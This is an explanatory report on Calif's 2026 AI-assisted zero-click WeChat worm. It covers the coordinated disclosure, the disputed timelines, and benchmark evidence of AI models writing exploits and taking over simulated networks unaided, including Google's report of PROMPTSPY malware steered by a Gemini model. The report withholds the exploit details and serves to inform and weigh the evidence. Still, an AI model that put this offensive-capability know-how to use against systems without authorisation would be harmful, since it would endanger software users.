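# The AI-assisted WeChat worm built by the security firm Calif in 2026

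## What happened, and what a reader needs to know first

WeWorm is a demonstration computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from one account or device to the next. It targeted WeChat, the messaging and payment app that nearly everyone in China uses. Calif, a security company in Palo Alto, California, built the worm with the help of AI in the summer of 2026 and announced it on 8 September. The worm could take over a WeChat account through an incoming call and then call that person's contacts. Calif ran it on its own test phones and never released it. Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat, had blocked the attack for all users before Calif published. Five days after the announcement, Chen Yixin, the head of China's civilian intelligence and secret police agency, the Ministry of State Security, published a detailed warning about AI and national security.

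*WeWorm* (2026), Calif's own write-up, describes a demonstration using two Android phones and an iPhone. The first phone called the second and took over its WeChat account while it was still ringing. The second then did the same to the third. Calif says that AI can already do most of the work of building such a worm, which would once have taken a larger team months. That claim about AI drew attention well beyond the security industry, but it is harder to check than the existence of the flaw.

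### The security terms

Almost every large program contains mistakes, and a *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a mistake that an attacker could use. An older one in WeChat will do as an example. Zero Day Initiative's *Tencent WeChat WXAM Decoder Stack-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2021) is a public notice about a component that copied incoming data into a fixed space in memory without first checking that the data would fit. (The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and passes them on to the software's makers.)

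An *exploit* is a program or procedure that uses a flaw. Someone who finds a flaw may still need to develop an exploit for it. By Calif's timeline, its engineers had their first working exploit for WeChat on Android a week after they learned of the flaw. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. The WeChat flaw was a zero-day when Calif reported it to Tencent.

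Some of the most serious flaws allow *remote code execution*, which means an attacker can run commands on someone else's device from a distance. The 2021 WeChat flaw was of this kind and scored 8.8 on the usual ten-point severity scale. But it worked only if the victim visited a malicious page or opened a malicious file.

A *zero-click* attack works without any action by the victim. As an earlier example, the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reports in *Thông qua cuộc gọi WeChat có thể chiếm quyền smartphone* that WhatsApp patched a flaw in 2025 that attackers may already have used against chosen targets. WeWorm also fits the definition because it worked whether the victim answered the call or left the phone untouched. Declining the call stopped that attempt, but an attacker could call again at night.

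The best-known recent *worm* is probably WannaCry, which in 2017 infected more than 300,000 machines in 150 countries and held their data for ransom, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). Zero-click worms particularly worry defenders because they can spread without fooling anyone, so people have very little chance to slow them down.

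Under *coordinated disclosure*, researchers who find a flaw report it privately to the maker and publish only after a fix or an agreed delay. Zero Day Initiative's *Tencent WeChat WXAM Decoder Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2021) describes another old WeChat flaw, which was reported to Tencent in September 2020 and made public in February 2021. Calif followed a similar process in 2026. It reported the flaw its worm used in July and published in September, but withheld the technical details.

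Tencent's remedy included a *server-side fix*, a protection that a company applies on its own computers, so that users need not update the app.

Known flaws usually receive a *CVE*, a number that identifies them in a public catalogue. For example, POODLE, a weakness in an old standard for encrypting web traffic, is CVE-2014-3566. According to TNW's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*, the trade site The Hacker News could not find a CVE for the WeChat flaw in September 2026.

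### What a WeChat account holds

WeChat began as a messaging and calling app, but it now does so much more that the press calls it a "super app". Help Net Security's *“Zero-click” WeChat worm could hijack accounts and spread via a single call* (2026) lists its uses as text, voice and video messaging, mobile payment, shopping, ride-hailing, food delivery, government services and social media. Businesses, newspapers and public bodies reach their readers through "official accounts", and small applications called "mini programs" open within WeChat without separate installation. A person in China may therefore use one account to message family, pay for lunch, book a taxi and deal with a government office.

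Tencent runs the service in two versions, Weixin for mainland China and WeChat for everyone else, and reports their users together. Tencent (2026) counted 1.439 billion monthly active users on 30 June 2026, 2% more than a year earlier. The third-quarter figure was 1.45 billion, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc*. Most users live in China, but Chinese communities abroad also ordinarily use the app to keep in touch, which is one reason an American newspaper and the White House took an interest.

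WeChat's user count is an upper bound on the number of people WeWorm could have reached, though it is often quoted as if it were that number. Calif demonstrated the attack on Android and iPhone versions of the app. WeChat also exists for HarmonyOS (Huawei's operating system), Windows, Mac and Linux, and Calif declined to tell The Hacker News whether it had tested those versions. Neither Calif nor Tencent, which owns WeChat, has published a full list of affected versions.

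Calif says that a successful call let it read and send messages, make calls and act on the account owner's behalf. It does not say that it moved money, and TechRadar's *Experts build WeChat worm* notes that WeChat Pay, the app's payment service, has its own authentication and risk controls. The flaw by itself did not give access to the rest of the phone. Calif says an attacker would have to combine it with other Android and iPhone flaws to get that access, and it has not published such a combination.

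The contact list may matter as much as the wallet. The attack worked only if the caller was on the victim's friend list, because WeChat, like many messaging apps, gives trusted contacts more privileges than strangers. This restriction blocks unknown callers but not an attacker who has already taken over a friend's account. People may well act on a message that seems to come from a cousin, even if they would be wary of one from a stranger.

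### Calif

Thai Duong, Calif's chief executive, was born in Saigon and worked on security and cryptography at Google for twelve years. He co-discovered BEAST, CRIME and POODLE, three attacks on the encryption that protects web traffic. Calif says on its staff page that it has 60 people on five continents. Those listed include Bruce Dang, Michał Zalewski and co-founder An Trinh. Dang worked at Microsoft's security response centre, where he analysed Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and later at Apple. Zalewski wrote afl-fuzz, a widely used tool that finds bugs by feeding a program many slightly altered inputs. Trinh has a background in penetration testing, which involves breaking into clients' systems at their request.

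That business is still a large part of Calif's work. Calif says on its home page that half its work is "securing AI" and the other half is more traditional security engineering. The AI half includes attacking models and the systems around them to find weaknesses, and measuring how well a model can hack real targets. Calif also builds automated pipelines that find, exploit and patch bugs, and hands over the pipelines to customers. The traditional half ranges from testing data centres to inspecting companies that a client is about to buy. Charities get steep discounts or free help.

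The home page also displays the logos of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, along with some thirty others, under the words "In good company". It does not call them clients, and the evidence of a working relationship is uneven:

- For Anthropic it is plain. The company's deputy head of security, Jason Clinton, writes in a testimonial that Calif broke through to critical assets and so helped Anthropic lock down its systems.
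- A security researcher at Google, Andy Nguyen, writes that his team has engaged Calif for several assessments, though he does not mention Google DeepMind.
- Calif helps the maintainers of open-source software find and fix flaws under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet.
- For xAI there is only the logo.

Calif does say in general terms that it partners with "frontier labs", meaning the companies that build the most advanced models.

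Calif's expertise makes its WeWorm claims more credible. People with this record can tell a working exploit from a program that merely crashes, and faking a demonstration would seriously harm a firm that depends on its reputation among security engineers. Readers don't have to rely on Calif's word that the flaw existed, because a Tencent spokeswoman confirmed it to The New York Times.

Calif's commercial interest matters more for its claims about AI. The company sells AI-driven vulnerability research, and a story in which AI does most of the work on a worm within days is good advertising for that service. Calif also argues that curtailing AI development would be the wrong response, because AI lets defenders find and fix flaws quickly. That is a convenient conclusion for a company that partners with AI labs. The claims may still be true, but those about how fast the work went and how people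 and AI divided it need independent support, and so far there is little. Calif has not named the models it used, so outsiders cannot try to repeat the work. Perhaps the most useful evidence is Duong's remark to The New York Times that his team had to "babysit the entire process", since it runs against Calif's commercial interest.

Calif warns that AI is putting such capabilities in the hands of less skilled people. Its own team was extremely skilled, which also limits what the case can show about other attackers.

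### Where the information comes from

Nearly all public information about WeWorm traces back to Calif or Tencent. Calif's write-up is the fullest account, with videos of the attack, a description of the three-phone demonstration and a dated timeline from July to September. It defers the technical analysis to a conference talk. A much shorter announcement on Calif's blog presents the case as an example for cooperation between the United States and China. Both are first-hand accounts from Calif, which wanted the attention.

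The New York Times published a report by Dustin Volz on the same day. Calif had let the newspaper follow its work and timed its own article to match, so the report was not an independent discovery. According to TNW's account of the report, Volz also drew on people outside the company, including the Tencent spokeswoman, an official who acknowledged that Calif had briefed the White House, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the US National Security Agency. Nguyen had reviewed the research before publication, so he is the closest the case has to an outside examiner. Several other stories, such as Semafor's *US firm alerts WeChat to AI hacking tool* (2026), mostly repeat what Volz reported.

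Tencent has said little. In a statement to the news agency AFP, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried, it said that it had investigated Calif's report, that a fix was live on its servers for all users, and that it had "no evidence that the issue was exploited or that any user was affected". Tencent did not explain how it looked for such evidence, and it has its own reasons to sound reassuring. But Calif, which has every incentive to stress the danger, does not report any real attack either.

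The most useful press reports came from writers who went back to the companies with questions. Swati Khandelwal of The Hacker News compared Calif's headline figures with its timeline and noticed that they did not obviously agree. The site also asked whether Tencent had fixed the underlying flaw or only blocked this exploit, and Calif said it could not comment. In *Researchers Build WeChat Zero-Click Worm Hijacking Phones via Calls*, written for Infosecurity Magazine, Poireault (2026) reported that Calif had used both open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models from leading American labs, but would not say which. TNW says it has not tested the exploit, and no other outlet has reported testing it.

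Some secondhand accounts contain errors. TechRadar attributes to Tencent the statement that the exploit had been "mitigated for all users", but the phrase matches Calif's write-up. *AI-Developed Worm Exploits WeChat Vulnerability, Threatens Over a Billion Accounts* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), makes a more serious error by claiming that the worm "directly led to unauthorized account breaches". Nothing Calif or Tencent has said suggests that this happened. The only accounts WeWorm is reported to have taken over were on Calif's own test phones.

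## Before July 2026: what AI could already do with software flaws

When Calif turned to WeChat in July 2026, security researchers had been arguing for three months about how good AI had become at hacking. They often conflated three abilities: finding a flaw, writing an exploit for one, and running a whole attack without a person directing each step. A model can be strong at one and weak at another, and the quality of the evidence for each varies considerably. Calif's claims mainly concern the first two, since its engineers chose the target and supervised the work.

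### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Most of the argument was about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own and open-source code. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said it did this because AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws, and less careful developers would soon have similar models.

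Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check very few of them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical account, says that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so describing them would be irresponsible. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which will let readers confirm later that it had them in April. It also paid outside specialists to review a sample of 198 reports, and they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

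Nobody outside Calif knows whether Mythos Preview was among its unnamed models.

### Finding flaws

One of the flaws Anthropic could publish was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another was a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

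The searches relied on many runs. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total is the fairer figure. Any account of a single success, including Calif's, similarly understates the cost if it leaves out the searches that found nothing.

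On 11 June, the research group Epoch AI published the fullest outside check of Mythos, using public evidence rather than its own tests of the model. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches much more cautious conclusions about finding flaws than about exploiting them, partly because the evidence on finding them was poor. No benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had added to the public CVE catalogue. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

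That looks like proof, but Epoch AI did not treat it as such. Project Glasswing had brought a surge of spending as well as a new model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them on the same scale. AISLE, a startup, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. (Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this objection only goes so far.)

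The best counter-example is curl, a code library whose maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Since curl is among the most heavily audited programs, there may have been little left to find.

Some Glasswing participants were more enthusiastic. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, though the claim also covered OpenAI's models, and Anthropic had given participants free credits. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was perhaps as good as an elite researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good. The practical gain was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered, both of which save people time.

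By July, then, an AI system finding a serious flaw in a popular program was no longer surprising in itself.

### Writing exploits

The improvement in exploiting flaws was much clearer. In March Anthropic wrote that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one test Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to turn flaws it had found in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits, and succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in the next version of Firefox.

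Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a way to run code remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning. This is directly relevant to Calif's warning about less skilled attackers, but it is an anecdote, and Anthropic does not say how often such requests failed. The model could not produce a working exploit for every flaw it found, including a serious one in a program for running virtual machines.

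Two new academic benchmarks gave firmer numbers in May. Both give the model a known flaw, so they measure exploit-writing and not discovery. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, published Anthropic's results:

- ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 old flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Mythos Preview reached the top level, running code of its own choosing, on 21 of them. No other model did so even once in the standard set-up.
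- ExploitGym, which the University of California, Berkeley and others developed, uses 898 old flaws in a wider range of software. Within a two-hour limit, and with some standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them as intended. Opus 4.6 managed 15.

ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the benchmark's flaws allow this kind of attack, so Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly a quarter of the feasible ones. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, and ExploitBench's developers then verified the results.

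Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly about exploits, into a single index and plotted each model's score against its release date. Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a wide 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, models would have reached its score in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months.

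Some commentators had said that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI attributed this partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score. One weakness of the index is that many of its scores come from the developers' own documents. But the Firefox test and the new benchmarks also indicate that exploit-writing had improved sharply, so that conclusion seems sound.

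Nearly all the published detail was about open-source programs, whose code a model can read. WeWorm went beyond what the benchmarks had measured, both because Tencent does not publish WeChat's code and because Calif's exploits had to work on actual phones.

Restricting one model could not contain the ability for long. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that a leading open-weight model trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. Calif used both open-weight and closed models in its WeChat work.

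### Running an attack unaided

The British AI Security Institute also provides the best evidence on whole attacks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025. Each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, so to test a whole operation, the institute built a simulated company network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

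These numbers were out of date about a month later. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. GPT-5.5 took over the first network in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute also estimates the longest task that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Only six of the test tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so the estimates for the strongest models are rough.

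These simulated networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. The results are also weak evidence about WeWorm, because Calif describes AI as helping to build the worm and does not mention a model steering it from phone to phone. By contrast, Gizmodo describes the University of Toronto's June 2026 prototype as looking for different flaws on each device.

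### Criminal use and an official warning

The evidence had come from laboratories and invited partners until 11 May, when Google reported a case involving criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a zero-day exploit for a popular web-based tool for administering computer systems. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password. Several criminal groups had planned to use the exploit on a large scale. Google said this was the first time it had identified attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop.

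Google based the attribution mainly on the exploit's code. The script contained many explanatory comments like those in teaching material and an apparently invented severity score, and its layout resembled a textbook example. Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, but did not believe they had used its own model, Gemini. The flaw was also a mistake in the program's logic, a type that language models are fairly good at noticing and conventional testing tools tend to miss.

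This is good evidence that AI wrote much of the script, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google published no record of the criminals' conversations with a model.

The exploit was also much less powerful than a zero-click attack, since the attacker needed a valid username and password. Google said that finding the exploit may have prevented its use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably hindered them, and that the software's maker has issued a patch.

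The same Google report describes a modest real-world example of AI running part of an attack. PROMPTSPY, malicious software for Android, used a Gemini model to decide what to do next on an infected phone. Google said it had disabled the attacker's accounts and other resources, and had found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store.

On 22 June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about AI. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and fundamentally transform both attack and defence (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, without saying how many. They expected AI to lower the barriers for attackers and shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its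 use in an attack. They urged defenders to use AI too, but most of their advice was familiar, such as installing security updates faster and replacing unsupported systems.

The agencies gave no data and named no model in their statement, so it shows what they believed but adds little independent evidence. Their prediction is also too vague to test strictly. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that vulnerability reports had reached record levels since June, but that nobody had yet observed a proportionate rise in attacks.

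### What zero-click attacks used to cost

Calif says a worm on this scale used to take a larger team months to build. The best public records for comparison concern NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells the phone spyware Pegasus to governments. In 2019 it made zero-click attacks on more than 1,400 people through a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature. WhatsApp sued, and in May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay more than $167 million in damages. NSO's executives had to testify at the trial about a business that normally keeps its costs secret.

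*Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025), a TechCrunch article based on more than 1,000 pages of court transcripts, reports that NSO's research unit, which finds flaws and works out how to exploit them, spent about $52 million in 2023 and $59 million in 2024. NSO and its parent company together employed 350 to 380 people. According to *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025), a statement from WhatsApp's owner, Meta, NSO admitted to spending tens of millions of dollars a year on ways to install its spyware.

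Between 2018 and 2020, European governments paid NSO a standard $7 million, which according to The Jerusalem Post allowed them to hack 15 devices at a time. "Covert vectors", which probably included zero-click attacks, cost about $1 million more. NSO's head of research testified that any zero-click method was "a significant milestone" for Pegasus. The company had three versions of its WhatsApp attack and kept using one until May 2020, months after WhatsApp had sued.

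These figures show that zero-click attacks were the work of well-funded organisations, as Calif says. They do not give the cost of a single exploit, because NSO's budget covered many methods and its customers were paying for a reliable product that gave access to the whole phone. Calif's demonstration took over only one app. Pegasus was also not a worm, since its customers chose their targets.

The court records do not show how long an exploit took to develop either. The nearest public estimate comes from Project Zero (2026), a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software. In January, after working on a zero-click attack against Google's Pixel phones, the team wrote that a well-resourced attacker could almost certainly find the flaws for such an attack on Android in "person-weeks" (weeks of one person's work).

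That is much less than a larger team working for months. But Project Zero estimated only the time needed to find the flaws. Writing reliable exploits for both Android and iPhone and turning them into a worm would take longer, so Calif's estimate of months may well be right for the whole job. It is probably too high for the search alone, and AI would then have saved less time there than a comparison between months and Calif's claimed week and a half suggests.

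## July and August 2026: how the flaw was found and the worm built

The main public record of how Calif built WeWorm is the timeline at the end of the company's write-up. According to the timeline, Calif's AI discovered the flaw "sometime in July", and the company's engineers became aware of the discovery on 23 July. They finished a working exploit for WeChat on Android on 30 July and another for the iPhone on 2 August. By 11 August they had a "polished" demonstration of the worm on both systems.

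The timeline separates when the AI found the flaw from when the engineers learned of it. Calif does not explain the gap, which could be a few hours or as much as three weeks. Probably the AI searched without an engineer following every step, and someone later spotted the flaw in its results. But the entry refers to the "engineering team", so another group at Calif may have run the search and passed on the finding.

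Calif told Tencent about the flaw on 24 July, six days before it had an exploit, so Tencent had notice of the flaw the whole time Calif was building the exploits and the worm. Help Net Security incorrectly says that Calif weaponised the flaw before reporting it. Researchers may reasonably keep working on a flaw after reporting it, because a working exploit settles whether an attacker could do more than crash the program, which a bug report often leaves open.

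Calif has said little about the flaw, which it calls a "memory corruption issue in WeChat's VoIP stack", the part of the app that handles voice calls over the internet. Memory corruption is a broad class of errors in which a program overwrites memory it should leave alone. Calif has not said which kind this was.

At least one press account suggests that the bug was a logic flaw, like the one behind the criminal exploit that Google reported in May, rather than a memory error. Việt Anh (2026), in *Mã độc AI chấn động thế giới*, a feature from the Vietnamese site Znews, writes that the AI analysed source code and detected complex logic flaws, though Tencent keeps WeChat's source code private.

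### How long the work took

Higher up the same page, Calif gives much shorter times than its timeline seems to allow. It says its team, working with AI, found the flaw and wrote the first exploit "in about two days", and that building the worm "took one more week". Calif's short blog announcement gives only the two-day figure.

| Stage | Calif's summary | Calif's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw and writing the first exploit | About two days | 7 days from the engineers' learning of the flaw to the Android exploit |
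| Building the worm | One more week | 12 days from the Android exploit, or 9 from the iPhone exploit |
| Everything | About nine days | 19 days, plus an unknown period before 23 July |

According to TNW, The Hacker News spotted the difference and noted that Calif did not say in its post whether the shorter figures count only working time.

If they do, the two sets of figures are fairly consistent. Calif could not use its WeChat accounts from 25 to 28 July, four of the seven days between learning of the flaw and finishing the first exploit. That leaves three days, close to "about two", and Calif finished the exploit the day after it got its accounts back. Calif does not say that the ban delayed its work, but testing an attack on WeChat calls must be difficult without a WeChat account.

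Thai Duong, Calif's chief executive, told Việt Anh that the team visited Tencent's office in Palo Alto, talked to security agencies and to Vinh Nguyen, the former National Security Agency data scientist, and shared ideas at Columbia University. It then went to Barcelona to finish the demonstration. Việt Anh gives no dates for these trips, but if this was the demonstration in the timeline, the team spent some of the 19 days on travel and meetings.

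Part of the remaining gap may be because Calif dates the "polished" demonstration, and a rougher version of the worm may have worked some days earlier. It is unclear whether "one more week" starts with the Android exploit on 30 July or the iPhone exploit on 2 August. If it starts with the iPhone exploit, the week ends on 9 August, only two days before the date Calif gives, but neither of Calif's short figures includes the three days between the two exploits.

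The AI's search is harder to fit into the timeline. Calif's two days include finding the flaw, but the AI had already found it when the engineers' seven days began. Calif has not published how long the AI searched, how many times it ran or what the search cost. It also has not said whether the two days include the time its staff spent preparing the AI.

There is no good reason to doubt the dates, since a company that wanted to exaggerate its speed would hardly have published a timeline that undercuts its own headline figure. The 19 days are the better measure of how soon a finished worm could follow the discovery of a flaw, even if interruptions lengthened them. Working time is a better measure of how much labour the job took, but only if the number of people is known, and Calif has not given it. Two days' work could mean two person-days for one engineer or 20 for a team of ten, so Calif's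 figure cannot be properly compared with Project Zero's estimate of "person-weeks" for the search alone.

The benefit of AI also appears larger or smaller depending on whether one counts nine days or 19. Calif says the work would once have taken "a larger team" months. If that meant three months, nine days would be ten times as fast, and 19 days less than five times as fast. Neither calculation accounts for the larger team's size, which Calif does not give.

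Several reports made the contrast sharper than Calif's write-up does:

- Poireault wrote that Calif developed its exploits, in the plural, in two days. The figure covers only the first one, for Android.
- The news agency AFP, in The Standard's *China's WeChat makes fix after US firm shows AI hack risk*, gave two days as the time for finding the flaw alone. Calif's figure also includes the first exploit.
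- ПРАЙМ's *ИИ создал червя, способного взломать сотни миллионов аккаунтов WeChat* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the New York Times article, says that such tools used to take years of manual work. Việt Anh also writes of years. Calif's write-up says months.

### The three-phone demonstration

Calif's demonstration used two Android phones, both Google Pixel 10a models, and an iPhone 17e. One Pixel called the iPhone and took over its WeChat account while the iPhone was ringing. Calif then used the iPhone to attack the other Pixel in the same way. Calif said each takeover took only seconds. It also published separate videos of the Android and iPhone exploits.

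The demonstration therefore consisted of two takeovers, the second launched from the phone taken over in the first. The worm went from Android to iPhone and back to Android, which is about the minimum needed to support Calif's claim that it spreads across both systems. Calif claims only that WeWorm is the first zero-click worm to spread *through WeChat calls* across the two. ПРАЙМ describes it more loosely as the first known attack of this kind on iOS and Android to need no action from the victim. Zero-click attacks on phones existed years earlier, including NSO Group's attacks through WhatsApp.

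Kiến Thức reported that Calif had told The Hacker News it tested WeChat 8.0.76 for Android and 8.0.75 for the iPhone, the releases just before Tencent's update of 21 August. The tests ran on iOS 26.6 and several older versions of Android.

It is less clear how much the worm did by itself in the demonstration. Xakep's *Создан червь для WeChat, который распространяется через входящие звонки* (2026), an article in a Russian computer security magazine, says that it could call other contacts independently after taking over an account. Calif likewise says that WeWorm can hijack an account and call the owner's friends. But Calif wrote of the test, "We then used the compromised iPhone to call the third phone", which leaves open whether a person started the second call. A test with three phones also provides little evidence of how the worm would have behaved among real users with long contact lists,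 so the published estimates of its spread are projections.

#### Who could call

The caller had to be on the victim's WeChat friend list, which Calif considers "not much of a barrier". Calif suggests that a sophisticated attacker might first take over a friend's account another way, such as through a flaw in a different app. Kiến Thức points out that Calif's post describes what attackers could do, and that Calif did not test all of it. In the demonstration, the first attacking phone's account was already on the victim's friend list.

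Some reports replaced the friend list with a list of phone numbers. Infobae's *Descubren vulnerabilidad en WeChat que permitía el secuestro de cuentas mediante llamadas* (2026) says that WeChat places a high level of trust in the phone numbers an account has stored, and describes the worm dialling them. ПРАЙМ has a similar version, as does Việt Anh, who attributes it to The New York Times. Calif's write-up does not mention phone numbers. The difference affects who could have made the call, since the numbers saved on a phone and the friends on a WeChat account may not be the same people. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Assisted WeChat Worm Put 1 Billion Accounts at Potential Risk* (2026) states the condition correctly.

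#### What the victim could do

A victim who answered would hear nothing, and the exploit would still succeed. Only declining the call stopped that attempt.

SC World's *New WeWorm tool hacks Android and iOS phones via WeChat calls* wrongly says that declining the call does not prevent the exploit. It credits Infosecurity Magazine, but Poireault's article there quotes Calif saying that declining does prevent it. Help Net Security and Infobae say that declining works only within the first few seconds, and Infobae attributes this to Calif. Calif's write-up does not include this limit. The two outlets may have inferred it from Calif's remark that exploitation takes only seconds, or Calif may have told reporters more than it published.

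#### What the attacker got

A successful call gave control of the WeChat account but not of the whole phone. Many headlines missed this distinction. Poireault's headline describes the worm as "Hijacking Phones", and SC World's says that it "hacks Android and iOS phones". Việt Anh writes that it can take control of the device even if nobody answers. Kiến Thức's headline is about taking over smartphones, but the article below it correctly says the flaw does not allow this. Xakep states that the attack did not compromise the phone.

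Calif is partly to blame for the confusion. Its write-up warns that attackers could compromise "over a billion phones (or accounts)", as if the two were interchangeable. Calif also says WeWorm could lead to full control of a device, but it is referring to a further attack that uses other flaws and was not part of the three-phone demonstration.

The distinction matters to a phone's owner because control of the whole phone could also expose other apps, photographs and bank codes sent by text message.

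### What the AI did and what people did

Calif writes that "AI can already do most of the work here" and describes its team's contribution as judgement about what to target and how to test it safely. Duong's remark that his team had to "babysit the entire process" suggests a larger human role. Việt Anh likewise reports that the team had to supervise the whole process closely, and calls the AI an effective assistant that did not build the attack from start to finish.

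Both statements can be true. AI could have done most of the work by volume, reading most of the code and writing most of the exploit, even if people had to watch and correct it throughout. But Duong's description implies that people did more than choose a target and keep the tests safe.

Before the search began, people at Calif decided to look at messaging apps, as part of a planned series on zero-click attacks, and chose WeChat. Calif told The Hacker News that it had also written "skills" (instructions that tell a model how to do a particular kind of task) to guide an AI through the attack surfaces of messaging apps, meaning the parts an outsider can reach. The AI found the WeChat flaw while using these skills.

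Calif's engineers had put some of their knowledge of where to look in a messaging app into the instructions, so the discovery was less independent than the phrase "our AI discovered the bug" suggests. That knowledge is a large part of what specialists in this field are paid for. The case is quite different from Anthropic's anecdote about engineers without security training who got an exploit from Mythos Preview overnight.

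Even so, the AI's claim to credit is strongest for finding the flaw. In its timeline, Calif names the AI as the discoverer and says its engineers learned of the flaw afterwards. AI discoveries of this kind were also no longer surprising by July 2026. But elsewhere on the page Calif says that "our team found the bug", working with AI, so its wording alone cannot settle how to divide the credit.

Calif gives even less detail about how it built the exploits and the worm. It does not say which parts the AI wrote, how often the AI went wrong or what the engineers did in response. The word "babysit" could describe very different kinds of work. If the engineers mainly made sure that nothing escaped from the test phones, the AI might have succeeded without them. If they repeatedly noticed wrong approaches and corrected the AI, the exploits depended partly on their expertise, and a less skilled team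 with the same models might have failed.

Because of that difference, Calif's own experience only weakly supports its warning about less skilled attackers. But written instructions are easy to copy, so people who could not have written Calif's skills might still be able to use them if they obtained them. Nobody has reported testing this with WeWorm. Records of the sessions would help by showing how often the engineers intervened and how many attempts failed, but Calif has not released any.

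On the public evidence, it is accurate to call WeWorm "AI-assisted", but not to say that AI created it, as ПРАЙМ's headline does.

### Which models Calif used

According to TNW, Calif told The New York Times, much as it had told Poireault, that it used a mix of open and leading American models, which it declined to name.

ПРАЙМ, citing The New York Times, reports that Calif's mix of models included Anthropic's Mythos. This conflicts with TNW's account of the same Times article. Việt Anh, who also draws on the Times, mentions Mythos only as an example of a new generation of models that can find thousands of unknown flaws. He describes Calif's models simply as open-source ones combined with leading American commercial ones. ПРАЙМ may well have merged a general remark about Mythos with the description of Calif's tools.

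The claim is therefore unsupported, though it may be true. Mythos was an obvious candidate for such a job in July 2026, and Calif has worked for Anthropic, but that work does not show that Calif had access to the model or used it on WeChat.

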